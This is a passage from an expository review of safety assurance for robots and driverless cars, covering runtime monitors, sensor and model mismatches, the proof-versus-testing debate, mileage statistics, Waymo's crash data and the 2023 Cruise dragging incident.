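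Later work added the verifier to existing planners. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) tested this in simulation on critical situations recorded in real city traffic. The car carried out only safe manoeuvres, even when its planner ignored all other road users. The guarantee is "legal safety", meaning the car does not cause an accident as long as others obey traffic rules, but it is not protected from drivers who break them.

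Model checking can also work during operation if the model is small enough. An earlier project had tried the model checker SPIN with a simulated car, but compiling the model and passing messages took about three seconds, although the search itself took only 20 milliseconds. Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, wrote a tiny checker that runs inside the robot's own program. When the laser scanner detects an obstacle, the program builds a model of the immediate surroundings with about 15 states. The checker then tests this specification:

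¬(safe U (safe ∧ horizon))

U means "until", and "horizon" means that the robot has open space ahead. The formula is true if no sequence of moves keeps the robot safe until it reaches such a place. If the formula is false, the counterexample is a plan for getting there safely.

The slowest plan took 21.6 milliseconds, against a deadline of 100. In 45 runs from a dead end, the robot never hit anything, while a controller that looked only one move ahead had three collisions in as many runs. In two further five-minute comparisons, the collision counts were zero and six, respectively. The method assumes that nothing around the robot moves and that errors in the scanner and motors stay within bounds. Its proofs are informal, and Chandler and colleagues accept that the robot might still get trapped in some places. The checker now does the planning instead of supervising a separate planner, so no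 independent component remains to catch an error in its model.

### Errors a monitor can miss

A monitor relies entirely on sensor readings, any of which may be wrong. Suppose the robot on the line measures distance to within 2 cm. A true distance of 0.80 m can produce any reading from 0.78 to 0.82 m, and the previous reading may also have been off by 2 cm. To avoid false alarms, the physics check has to accept anything from 0.76 to 0.84 m. A robot that has covered 23 cm instead of 20 cm can therefore pass, so the stopping rule needs a margin for errors the check cannot detect.

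Mitsch and Platzer extend ModelPlex to such partly observed systems. Their monitors account for the possible true values behind a measurement, and the proofs cover sensor uncertainty and disturbances such as wheel slip, within stated bounds. This deals well with noise but does not help when the sensor misses an obstacle entirely, because that is not a small error in a measured distance.

For some sensors, engineers can work out which obstacles a detector is certain to find. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) uses a laser-based detector that finds any obstacle of height y at distance x if y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the scanner and the algorithm. If k were 0.02 and b were 0.1 m, the detector would be certain to find a half-metre obstacle from 20 m away, but a 30 cm one only from 10 m. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² could then drive at no more than 10 m/s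 if it had to stop for the smaller obstacle, and slower still after allowing for its reaction time. The proof assumes that the scanner works properly and that obstacles do not move, though Bansal and colleagues note that it also covers vehicles moving away, as on a motorway with separated directions.

A single sensor fault may affect both the main controller and the monitor, as it could in *Safe-ROS*, where they share a laser scanner. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) includes shared sensors, power supplies, processors and timing among the things a safety case for a Simplex design has to examine. Nesti and colleagues reduce part of the risk by running the neural network and the supervisor in isolated areas of one chip. The supervisor should then keep working after a crash or cyberattack in the network's area, but the isolation cannot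 correct a bad reading from a shared sensor.

Even an accurate alarm may come too late to prevent a crash. Suppose the robot that needs a gap of 1.31 m drives onto a wet floor, where its brakes manage only 1 m/s². Nothing looks wrong until it brakes. It accelerates for a tenth of a second, as the rule allows, then brakes. After another tenth of a second its speed is 2.0 m/s instead of 1.9, and the physics check fails. The alarm triggers full braking, but the robot is already braking as hard as it can, and it hits the wall at about 1.5 m/s. The only protection is to allow for weak brakes in the model or to measure the grip before the robot depends on it.

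### A fallback for every state

Bansal and colleagues state the conditions a fallback must meet. The robot must start within a set of states where the fallback always has a safe action that leads to another state in the set. The monitor must never let the main controller take the robot out of that set. For the robot and the wall, the set consists of the states in which the robot has enough room to brake.

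Some machines cannot safely stop. Nesti and colleagues used a pendulum that a motor keeps balanced upright. If the motor stops, the pendulum falls, so the fallback has to be a controller that can recover from small tilts. They calculated a region of tilts and speeds from which this controller is certain to recover, and the monitor must switch to it before the pendulum leaves that region. A two-legged robot has a similar problem, with many more joints to control, because freezing in mid-stride may tip it over.

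An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air either. In Mitsch and Platzer's example, the fallback is to fly in a circle while another aircraft passes on a straight course. They require the circle's centre to be more than two radii from the other aircraft's path, on the correct side, when the manoeuvre begins. A pilot who flies straight until this condition fails can no longer use the fallback. The proof also assumes that the other aircraft keeps its speed and does not turn.

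On the ground, a normally safe action can cause harm in the wrong circumstances, as when a Cruise driverless car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over in San Francisco in 2023. One response is to let the supervisor switch among several fallbacks according to the situation, as Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) do in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. This enlarges the region in which the main controller may operate, and in their tests the robot stayed safe when they injected faults. However, engineers must then prove that more controllers are safe, as well as the switches between them.

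### Alarms that stop the work

A robot that brakes at every doubtful reading may be safe but useless. Bansal and colleagues measured this cost in a driving simulator, using a neural network that they had made blind to one parked obstacle. They ran each arrangement ten times:

| Arrangement | Obstacle in the car's lane | Harmless obstacle beside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | crashed every time | finished 100% of routes |
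| Plain supervisor | never crashed, finished none | finished 10% |
| Supervisor with lane information | never crashed, finished none | finished 70% |

The plain supervisor stopped for almost anything nearby because it could not determine which lane an obstacle was in. With lane information from the neural network, it braked hard only for obstacles in the car's own lane and otherwise eased off the accelerator. No supervised car finished a run when an obstacle was in its lane, partly because the test ended once a car stopped. In a separate simulator, the supervisor passed the obstacle's position to a planner that could search for another route, and the car finished 29 of 39 runs.

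The improvement makes the supervisor depend on lane detection, an unverified component, which Simplex designs normally avoid. Bansal and colleagues prove that a supervisor with lane information still protects against missed obstacles, provided that lane detection works. If obstacle detection and lane detection both fail, the car is at greater risk than with a supervisor that doesn't use lane information, but at no greater risk than with no supervisor. Bansal and colleagues treat the two kinds of detection as independent because neither uses the other's output. But one neural network produces both outputs from the same camera and laser scanner, so a single bad input might corrupt both.

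Althoff's group disputes that supervision must make a car drive too cautiously. In a Technical University of Munich press release about the city-traffic study (TUM, 2020), Althoff said that the safety module did not reduce driving performance in simulation. The verifier accounts for traffic rules and the exact planned path, so it can accept manoeuvres that a cruder supervisor would reject. The result therefore depends more on other drivers' behaviour and on a larger verification program.

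A robot that avoids unnecessary stops may still fail to finish its job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most supervisors check for collisions and unsafe local manoeuvres, but not whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. A delivery vehicle could make a series of safe detours and run out of battery before it arrives. Before the vehicle acts on a high-level command, the framework also checks that it can still reach its checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and keep within its remaining budget.

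## The view that testing and operating records must carry the argument

A supervisor compares the robot with a model, so it can miss whatever the model leaves out, as can every proof described so far. Some philosophers and safety engineers conclude that the main evidence for a robot's safety has to come from tests, trials and years of service. They accept that proofs find mistakes, but would not send a robot out among people on the basis of a proof alone.

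### A proof connects two descriptions

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith gave the argument its classic form in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper for a symposium on accidental nuclear war. The paper starts with a false alarm in 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The radar was picking up reflections from the rising moon, which its designers had not foreseen. The people assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York at the time.

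Smith asks whether a proof that the system was correct would have prevented the alarm, and argues that it would not:

1. Designers have to describe the world with a model, and a model is usable only because it leaves most of the world out.
2. They write both the specification and the program in the terms of that model.
3. A proof shows that anything that follows the program meets the specification. It connects two descriptions that share a model.
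4. The machine acts in the world itself, including the parts that the model omits.
5. The proof therefore does not establish that the machine will do what people want.

A program verified against a model of the sky that contains no moon can mistake the moon for missiles and still meet its specification. Smith would call the result "relative consistency" instead of correctness. Simulation has the same limit, because engineers build simulators from models too. People normally trust a program because it has worked for a long time in its real setting, and Smith considers a proof "at best added insurance" to that experience.

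James Fetzer, also a philosopher, went further in a 1988 article, "Program Verification: The Very Idea". According to Barwise's *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, Fetzer argued that mathematical certainty is possible for abstract things such as algorithms, but not for a program running on a computer, because that is a physical process and people know about physical processes only from experience, which never gives certainty. He concluded that no proof can guarantee how a program will perform, and that trying to provide such guarantees does more harm than good.

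The article provoked many angry letters. Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues (1989), in *Editorial Process Verification*, objected that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. Three other researchers replied that engineers can describe a computer down to its logic gates, and that a physical gate behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that the remaining difference hardly matters. If that difference ruled out verification, they argued, it would rule out physical science as well. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, refutes the claim that verification is impossible more quickly, by pointing out that any program provably meets a specification that is true of everything. This defeats the claim as worded, but such a proof doesn't show whether a robot is safe.

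The logician Jon Barwise gave the most useful reply, arguing that all applied mathematics depends on a match between model and world that mathematics cannot prove, and that people are right to rely on applied mathematics when experience supports the match. He thought the match was unusually good for a computer running a program, but much worse for a whole system, including its users and surroundings, because designers fail to anticipate some of the situations the system will meet. The two sides were closer than their letters suggested. Fetzer said that verification could exist as a branch of applied mathematics, and he would accept a program on proof alone if it ran a video game, but not if it controlled radiation therapy (Fetzer, 1990).

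Barwise thought people could model things like a robot's processor well, but the robot's surroundings, which include children, glass doors and wet floors, are harder to model. Smith's argument does not show that any particular model is wrong. Engineers can measure whether a robot's brakes achieve a deceleration of 2 m/s² and then use the stopping-distance theorem with more confidence, but they cannot measure a condition that nobody has thought of.

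### Situations that nobody listed

Nancy Leveson, one of the ten signatories of the 1989 letter against Fetzer, later took a position close to Smith's. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". A proof that software meets an unsafe requirement does not make the software safe.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, finds the same weakness in road-vehicle standards. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) criticise the standards for concentrating on known hazards and for assuming that a human supervises the vehicle.

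Koopman's 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* shows how hard it would be to complete the list. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the pole is not fixed in the ground, the person is probably a construction worker, and the car must wait until the worker turns the sign round. Pedestrians, poles and stop signs are common, and only the combination is unusual. Koopman's team also found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction sites.

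Some unexpected problems appear only when a fleet is large. *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* describes how a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 stalled hundreds of driverless Waymo taxis and snarled traffic across the city. A company that tested a few cars at a time would have had little chance to see this.

Engineers cannot prove anything about a situation that is missing from their model. They can put cars on the road, record unexpected situations and correct the causes, both before and after release. But Koopman (2018) gives an example in which this barely helps. In it, a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles, and its developers drive it for a billion miles, fixing the cause of every surprise they see.

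| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | once in 100 million miles | once in 100 billion miles |
| Share of kinds seen in a billion miles | all, about ten times each | about 1% |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | very long, if every fix works | 1.01 million miles |

Two cars can start with the same failure rate, yet the same test programme can make one nearly perfect and leave the other almost unchanged. The developers can at least tell from their log which car they have. If nearly every surprise in it is of a new kind, they have the second car, and many more kinds remain undiscovered.

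Koopman therefore does not expect driving the cars and fixing the problems that appear to be enough. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) calls for cars that can detect when a situation is new to them. Companies have remote staff who help when a car is unsure, much as people at Thule corrected the radar. This works only if the car asks for help, and Koopman warns that learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

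### How many miles it takes

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, calculate how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Let F be the probability of a fatal failure in any one mile. If the miles are independent, the probability of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true rate is no worse than F, this probability must be at most 5%:

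(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A car with the same fatality rate as human drivers would have a one in twenty chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That is the best case. The same reasoning requires about 435 million miles if one fatal crash happens on the way, and about 580 million if two do. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes, because the bell-curve formulas in earlier studies are inaccurate for such small numbers. More ambitious claims need far more driving, as Kalra and Paddock's results show:

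| What the driving should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than that of human drivers, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The true rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| A rate 20% better than that of human drivers (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

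Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a fleet can collect comparable evidence about them in about a seventieth of the distance. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot gather enough evidence about deaths by test driving before release. They recommend adding other methods, including simulation and mathematical modelling, but expect some uncertainty to remain even with these.

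### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft makers have faced a harder version of this problem for decades. Critical equipment in airliners must commonly have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defend this requirement as reasonable because, with 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years, it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

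Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer has no other information about it. Littlewood and Strigini derive the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run without failure for a given time, say 1,000 hours, has an even chance of running that long again without failure. For an even chance of running a billion hours without failure, it must first do so once, which would take one machine about 114,000 years.

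Finding and fixing faults soon brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In data from one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

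A fix can also introduce a new fault, and nothing limits how bad the new fault may be. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to become confident in a fix is to run the corrected program for a long time without a failure caused by the change. This is a serious difficulty for driverless cars because their developers keep changing the software. A fleet that covers five million miles a week would have to run a single version for 55 weeks without a fatal crash to reach 275 million miles. Retraining may also fail to fix the original problem. Koopman cites a 2026 *Wired* report about a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

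The limit these results place on what testing can show varies with the system, the evidence and the budget. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stressed this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, when they returned to the subject 20 years after their original paper. Faster computers now allow far more simulated testing, so the main doubt may be whether the test equipment itself is trustworthy.

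### What 271 million driverless miles show

The largest published record comes from Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crash rate with the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault and leaves out motorways because its taxis have driven too little on them.

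Over the same distance, the comparison predicts 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The injury crashes break down as follows:

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
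| Between vehicles, sideways | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

A peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* applied the same approach to the first 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, it found reductions of 92% for pedestrians, 82% for cyclists and 96% at intersections. The results have stayed much the same while the distance has grown almost fivefold.

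The comparison with human drivers depends on some judgement. People do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury figure based on an estimate that 32% go unreported. Without that correction, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The human figure includes drunk and tired drivers, and the comparison adjusts for place but not for time of day. Analysts also point out that the cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Remote staff help the cars, so the record does not measure the software alone. None of these factors seems large enough to explain the difference in injuries. Waymo publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis.

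Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths, and it does not report fatal crashes separately. Its figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even if none of the three was fatal, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million needed to show that it matches the national death rate for 2013. If all three were fatal, the record would rule out only rates above about 2.9 per 100 million miles. The large drop in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, since many of the same crashes cause both, but it is indirect evidence.

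Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Smith's objection applies here as much as to a proof, because the result depends on how well the simulator matches the road.

The company collected its road record after it began carrying passengers without a driver. It calls the record a retrospective check and uses other means, including an assurance case, to decide whether each new software version is ready. The crash data combine many versions because separating them would leave too few miles for each. Anyone who relies mainly on operating experience must therefore accept other grounds for the first driverless trips and for the first trips after each major change. Kalra and Paddock suggest limited pilot schemes and rules that change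 as evidence arrives.

Most robots will never have such a record. Twenty inspection robots working around the clock together log about 175,000 hours a year. If they run for five years without a failure, then by Littlewood and Strigini's formula the chance of another five failure-free years is 50%.

### Failures that only one method finds

People who favour proof can accept most of these criticisms and reply that proof and testing find different failures. Model checking found gaps in the satellite software that its developers' tests had missed, while only trials with volunteers revealed that some people pull too gently for the handover robot to detect.

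Proof and operating records can also support each other numerically. Littlewood and Strigini describe proof as evidence that a program has no faults of a certain kind, whereas an operating record is evidence about how often it fails. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* is a December 2025 post by a co-author of a paper that revisits Kalra and Paddock's problem. It argues that the realistic question is how far driving raises the confidence developers had before the driving began, since nobody builds a car without taking precautions.

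Suppose, for example, that proofs and other checks justify 90% confidence that a car's braking software has no deadly fault. Suppose also that a deadly fault, if there is one, would kill at the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles or faster. After n miles without such a death, confidence that the software has no deadly fault is at least

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−Fn))

This reaches 95% after about 69 million miles. If the developers had started with only 50% confidence, they would have needed 270 million.

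The saving depends on the initial 90%, which is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. The calculation also covers only faults that would show up at least that often. A situation missing from the model that occurs once in 100 billion miles would probably escape both the proof and the road test. The car would then have to recognise in time that something was wrong and still have a safe action available.

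## Whether the model matches the robot and its surroundings

People who favour proof and people who favour road testing agree that a proof applies to a robot only while the proof's assumptions hold. They disagree about how often those assumptions fail and how much harm results when they do.

### What the literature assumes

Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and runtime assurance. In each paper, they looked for guarantees, the assumptions that supported them, and any statement of what would happen if an assumption failed. They found 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions, and gave each assumption one or more of 14 tags, such as "timing" or "human behaviour".

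Of the 637 tags assigned to assumptions, 53.8% concern modelling, such as whether a simplified set of equations is close enough to the real machine. Another 19.0% concern outside conditions such as other vehicles and faults, and 18.7% concern physical matters such as timing and the limits of motors and brakes. Sensing and perception account for only 8.5%, and assumptions about human behaviour are among the rarest. Perception assumptions make up a smaller share of the assumptions supporting safety guarantees than of those supporting performance guarantees, even though failing to detect an obstacle can clearly cause a crash.

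Li and colleagues conclude that many guarantees depend on unstated assumptions about sensors. They ask researchers to give limits on noise, delay and missing readings, and to show how the guarantee weakens as the sensors get worse. One paper in their survey already does something like this. Its safety guarantee holds only if at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing, a condition that anyone with the robot's log can check.

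A survey of papers can count the assumptions researchers wrote down, but it cannot show how often those assumptions failed on robots. Authors may also have left out assumptions for lack of space. The survey excluded research on interaction between people and machines, which probably explains part of why it found few assumptions about people. Li and colleagues assigned the tags by hand, and warn that they may have given their broadest modelling tag to assumptions that belonged under sensing.

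### One wrong number

The gap of 1.31 m for a robot moving towards a wall at 2 m/s is based on its brakes achieving 2 m/s². If someone has just mopped the floor, the brakes might achieve only 1 m/s².

After accelerating for 0.1 s, as the rule allows, the robot is moving at 2.1 m/s and has 1.10 m left. On the wet floor it needs 2.1² / (2 × 1) = 2.205 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 1.5 m/s. To stop in time, it needed a starting gap of 2.41 m, which includes the 0.205 m it covered while accelerating.

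The proof is still correct for brakes of strength b, but an engineer set b to a value that was right for a dry floor.

Even a slight error in the model can lead to a collision. If the brakes are 5% weaker than the model assumes, the robot still has 5% of its energy when it reaches the wall. Since energy grows with the square of speed, it still has 22% of its speed and hits the wall at 0.47 m/s. This happens only if the robot began braking at the smallest permitted gap, so it can run for months on a false assumption without an accident.

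Wrong numbers are the simplest kind of mismatch, and engineers can often deal with them by choosing a more cautious number. Other kinds are harder to fix this way:

| What goes wrong | Example | Would a more cautious number help? |
|---|---|---|
| A parameter | A wet floor halves the braking | Yes, if it covers the worst floor |
| Missing physics | The robot skids sideways off its planned arc | Only once the model includes skidding |
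| A fault | A wheel jams | Only if the robot can still stop with the fault |
| Timing | A busy processor delays a decision | Yes, if the delay has a limit |
| An unlisted object | The scanner misses a glass door | No |
| People who adapt | Staff learn that the robot always stops, and start to walk in front of it | Only until their habits change again |

Muzy (2026) argues in *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* that timing deserves more attention, because engineers tend to treat delays, update rates and limited energy as implementation details when these determine which behaviours the machine can produce. A different problem is that people adapt to the robot, which makes the model out of date. Measurements of how pedestrians behaved before the robot arrived may not describe how they behave around it a year later.

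### A safe manoeuvre that did harm

Several mismatches can occur together. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped with her underneath. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 6 m at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise (2024) filed two investigation reports with California's utilities regulator, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent explains the second movement as follows:

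1. Just before the impact the pedestrian was so close to the car that its laser scanners could detect only her raised leg.
2. The collision software used the tracked positions of nearby objects to work out where the impact had occurred. Its position for the pedestrian was wrong, so it recorded a blow to the side of the car instead of the front.
3. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. A side collision triggered a move to the outermost lane.
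4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place.
5. The car stopped when a mismatch between the rotation of its wheels put it into a degraded state. Quinn Emanuel reports that it might otherwise have continued for up to 30 m.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The parts worked as intended, but the design relied on the software correctly locating a person after the car had hit them.

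Cruise had no formal proof of this behaviour, but the accident shows how easily a proof could have failed to rule out the danger. Suppose engineers had proved that after any collision the taxi reaches the roadside without touching an object it is tracking. The taxi would have met that specification while it dragged the pedestrian, because it was no longer tracking her.

The taxi's model of traffic also left out the possibility that the pedestrian and the other car might hit each other. The software predicted only whether either would enter the taxi's path. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the paths it predicted were consistent with such a collision almost two seconds before it happened. According to Exponent's summary, it may have been impossible for the taxi to avoid hitting the pedestrian, but Koopman, citing a later page of the same report, says that braking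 the moment she landed in the lane would have been enough.

The taxi was trying to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition", which in practice means a stable stop. Koopman argues that no car should move after a collision until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath. Remote staff had connected within about five seconds and could see and hear what was happening, but by then the taxi was already pulling over. A short wait would have let them intervene. Koopman also warns that Cruise commissioned both reports and that parts are blacked out, so they probably present the company as favourably as the facts allow.

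The US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2023), states in a recall notice for the software in 950 Cruise vehicles that moving to the roadside after a crash can increase the risk of injury. An NHTSA chronology gives Cruise's estimate that the flaw could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's fleet had driven a little over five million miles. If such collisions occur independently, the chance of at least one in that distance is between 5% and 39%, so ordinary driving would probably not have exposed the problem. A staged test with a dummy under the car could have exposed it, but only if someone had thought to test that situation.

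### Wider bounds and their price

One reply to all this is to make the proof allow for worse conditions. Mitsch and colleagues accept that verification cannot show whether a model is realistic, but their theorem works for any braking strength, so an engineer who distrusts the floor can use a lower figure. The robot then has to keep farther away or drive more slowly:

| Weakest braking the proof allows for | Gap needed at 2 m/s | Top speed with a gap of 1.31 m |
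|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 1.31 m | 2.0 m/s |
| 1 m/s² | 2.41 m | 1.4 m/s |
| 0.5 m/s² | 4.62 m | 1.0 m/s |

A single limit for wet and dry floors restricts the robot even when the floor is dry. Engineers could set a separate limit for each, but the proof would then assume that the robot can tell a wet floor from a dry one.

The robot needs even more space when several numbers are uncertain. With a person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s, it needs 3.03 m under the original assumptions. If engineers allow for a wet floor, a person moving at 2 m/s and decisions 0.2 s apart, it needs 7.64 m, which is more than many rooms offer. All three conditions may seldom occur at once, but a worst-case proof has to allow for it. If the robot can hardly move, its owner will be tempted to loosen the limits, and if they do, the proof no longer covers the robot.

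No bound on braking strength would have helped the pedestrian under the taxi, because widening bounds only helps with quantities already in the model.

### Checking recorded behaviour against the model

Conformance testing means recording what a robot does and checking whether the model permits it. To test the braking assumption, engineers could command a few hundred hard stops on the floors where the robot will work and record its speed every 0.1 s. The model requires the speed to fall by at least 0.2 m/s between readings until the robot stops. A drop of only 0.1 m/s would show that the brakes are too weak on that floor, even with no wall or pedestrian in the robot's path.

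Checking the braking model against hard stops is much faster than waiting for accidents, because every hard stop tests the brakes, while a collision happens only when the brakes are weak and something is in the way. If 299 randomly chosen stops all fit the model, engineers can say with 95% confidence that at least 99% of stops under the same conditions will fit it.

Li and colleagues recommend a standard form for claims like this one:

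Pr_D [ Pr_Ω [guarantee] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here D stands for the collection of the data and Ω for the robot's later runs. In the example, α is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. If many teams each repeated the whole exercise, at most 5% of them would pass a robot whose stops fit the model less than 99% of the time. The claim separates the risk that the test data are misleading, which δ limits, from the risk that a later stop doesn't fit the model, which α limits.

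For a robot that makes a thousand hard stops a day, 99% reliability could still mean ten failures a day. Showing that at most one stop in a million fails would take about three million stops without a failure. The result also applies only to conditions like those in the test. If the floor was always dry during the test, for example, the result doesn't cover stops on a wet floor.

Engineers can also measure how far the robot strays from the model and add that distance to the safety margin. If every real run stays within 5 cm of some run that the model permits, then a proof that the model always keeps more than 5 cm from obstacles also shows that the robot won't hit them. Recordings can support the 5 cm limit but cannot prove that every run stays within it.

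A model that permits more behaviour is easier to match, but fewer useful properties hold for it. If the model lets the robot do anything, it will fit every recording but cannot guarantee anything about what the robot will do. A stricter model may often fail to match, as in the simulated-car study by Bohrer and colleagues, where the physics checks failed two thirds of the time on the fast course. Comparing a model with reality is most useful when it leads to a better model, as it did for the robot that hands over a table leg.

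Muzy wants to make this part of engineering practice through a cycle in which engineers verify a model, run the system on its real hardware, compare the two behaviours, and revise the model or the conditions of execution until the two agree. Muzy illustrates the cycle with four classes of system and hypothesizes that making the conditions of execution explicit is enough to close the gap. For the taxi, it would not have been enough unless a test had included a person under the car. Muzy also says that existing verification methods apply mainly to closed systems, whose behaviour the model fully determines. This seems too strong, since the ground-robot theorem lets obstacles move in any direction up to a maximum speed.

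### Proofs over many surroundings at once

A proof about one map no longer applies once somebody moves a crate. Engineers can instead treat the layout as unknown and prove the property for every layout within stated limits. *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, by Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues, does this for a drone that flies from one point to another in a three-dimensional grid.

The drone follows fixed rules. It moves towards its destination, climbs one cell if an obstacle is in the way, and steps sideways to avoid a no-fly zone. The positions and sizes of the obstacles and zones are variables. A solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, then searches for an answer to this query:

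∃θ ∃X: Run(X, θ) ∧ ¬Φ(X, θ)

The solver looks for a layout θ and a flight X in which the drone follows its rules but still breaks the requirement Φ. Φ requires the drone to land at its destination within a fixed number of steps, never run out of battery and never enter an obstacle or a forbidden zone. Any solution gives the engineers a specific layout in which the mission fails. If the solver proves that there is no solution, the mission succeeds in every layout within the limits.

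There are far too many layouts to simulate one at a time. The ranges that Ul Ain and colleagues list for their "safe" region allow about 224 million combinations of position and size with one obstacle and one no-fly zone, and their experiments included up to four of each. On the smallest grid, 39,050 of 39,051 queries about the safe region ruled out any violation, and the other timed out.

The safe region is an easy case, though, because its obstacles lie away from the drone's usual route. In an example with two obstacles and two zones, all four had y coordinates of at least 38, while the drone's never exceeded 28. When obstacles could lie near the route, the solver found layouts in which the mission failed. Those failures are arguably more useful, because engineers can use them to see which layouts to rule out or which rule to improve.

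The model has no speed, no continuous motion and no moving obstacles. It checks only the cells the drone occupies at each step, so a diagonal move could clip a corner between two cells without the solver detecting it. Ul Ain and colleagues kept the model simple so that the mission could be checked before anyone selects an aircraft. Verifying a real flight would require a separate argument about motion.

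The approach still improves on assuming that the site looks exactly like one map, which is false whenever something moves. It assumes instead that the site has at most two obstacles, each within specified limits. This assumption can remain true through many changes, and an operator can check it before take-off. It fails if a crane swings across the route, because no layout in the family includes a moving crane.

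### Where someone can enforce the assumptions

An operator who controls the site can often make an assumption true instead of hoping that it is. On a public street or in a home, the robot usually has to take conditions as they come:

| Assumption | Fenced cell or closed site | Street or home |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the robot's path unexpectedly | A switch on the gate cuts the power, or trained staff keep to marked walkways | Anyone may enter, including small children |
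| The surface gives enough grip | The operator chooses the floor and can stop work when it is wet | Rain, ice, loose rugs and spilt drinks |
| Nothing moves faster than a set speed | Site rules and speed limiters on vehicles | Dogs, cyclists and speeding cars |
| The layout stays within known limits | The operator approves changes | Roadworks, parked vans and moved furniture |

Railways fall in between. The track fixes a train's path and signalling keeps other trains out of the section ahead, so a proof hardly needs assumptions about the vehicle's path or other traffic, which are among the hardest to justify for a car. But wet leaves can weaken a train's braking, and people and road vehicles can be on the track at a level crossing.

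The case for proof before deployment is therefore strongest where the operator controls the surroundings, as in the nuclear stores that *Safe-ROS* was designed for. But a fence that keeps people away from a robot also prevents the robot from helping them, so a care robot cannot rely on one. Where a fence works, it provides much of the safety itself, leaving the proof to cover the gate's logic and the robot's equipment.

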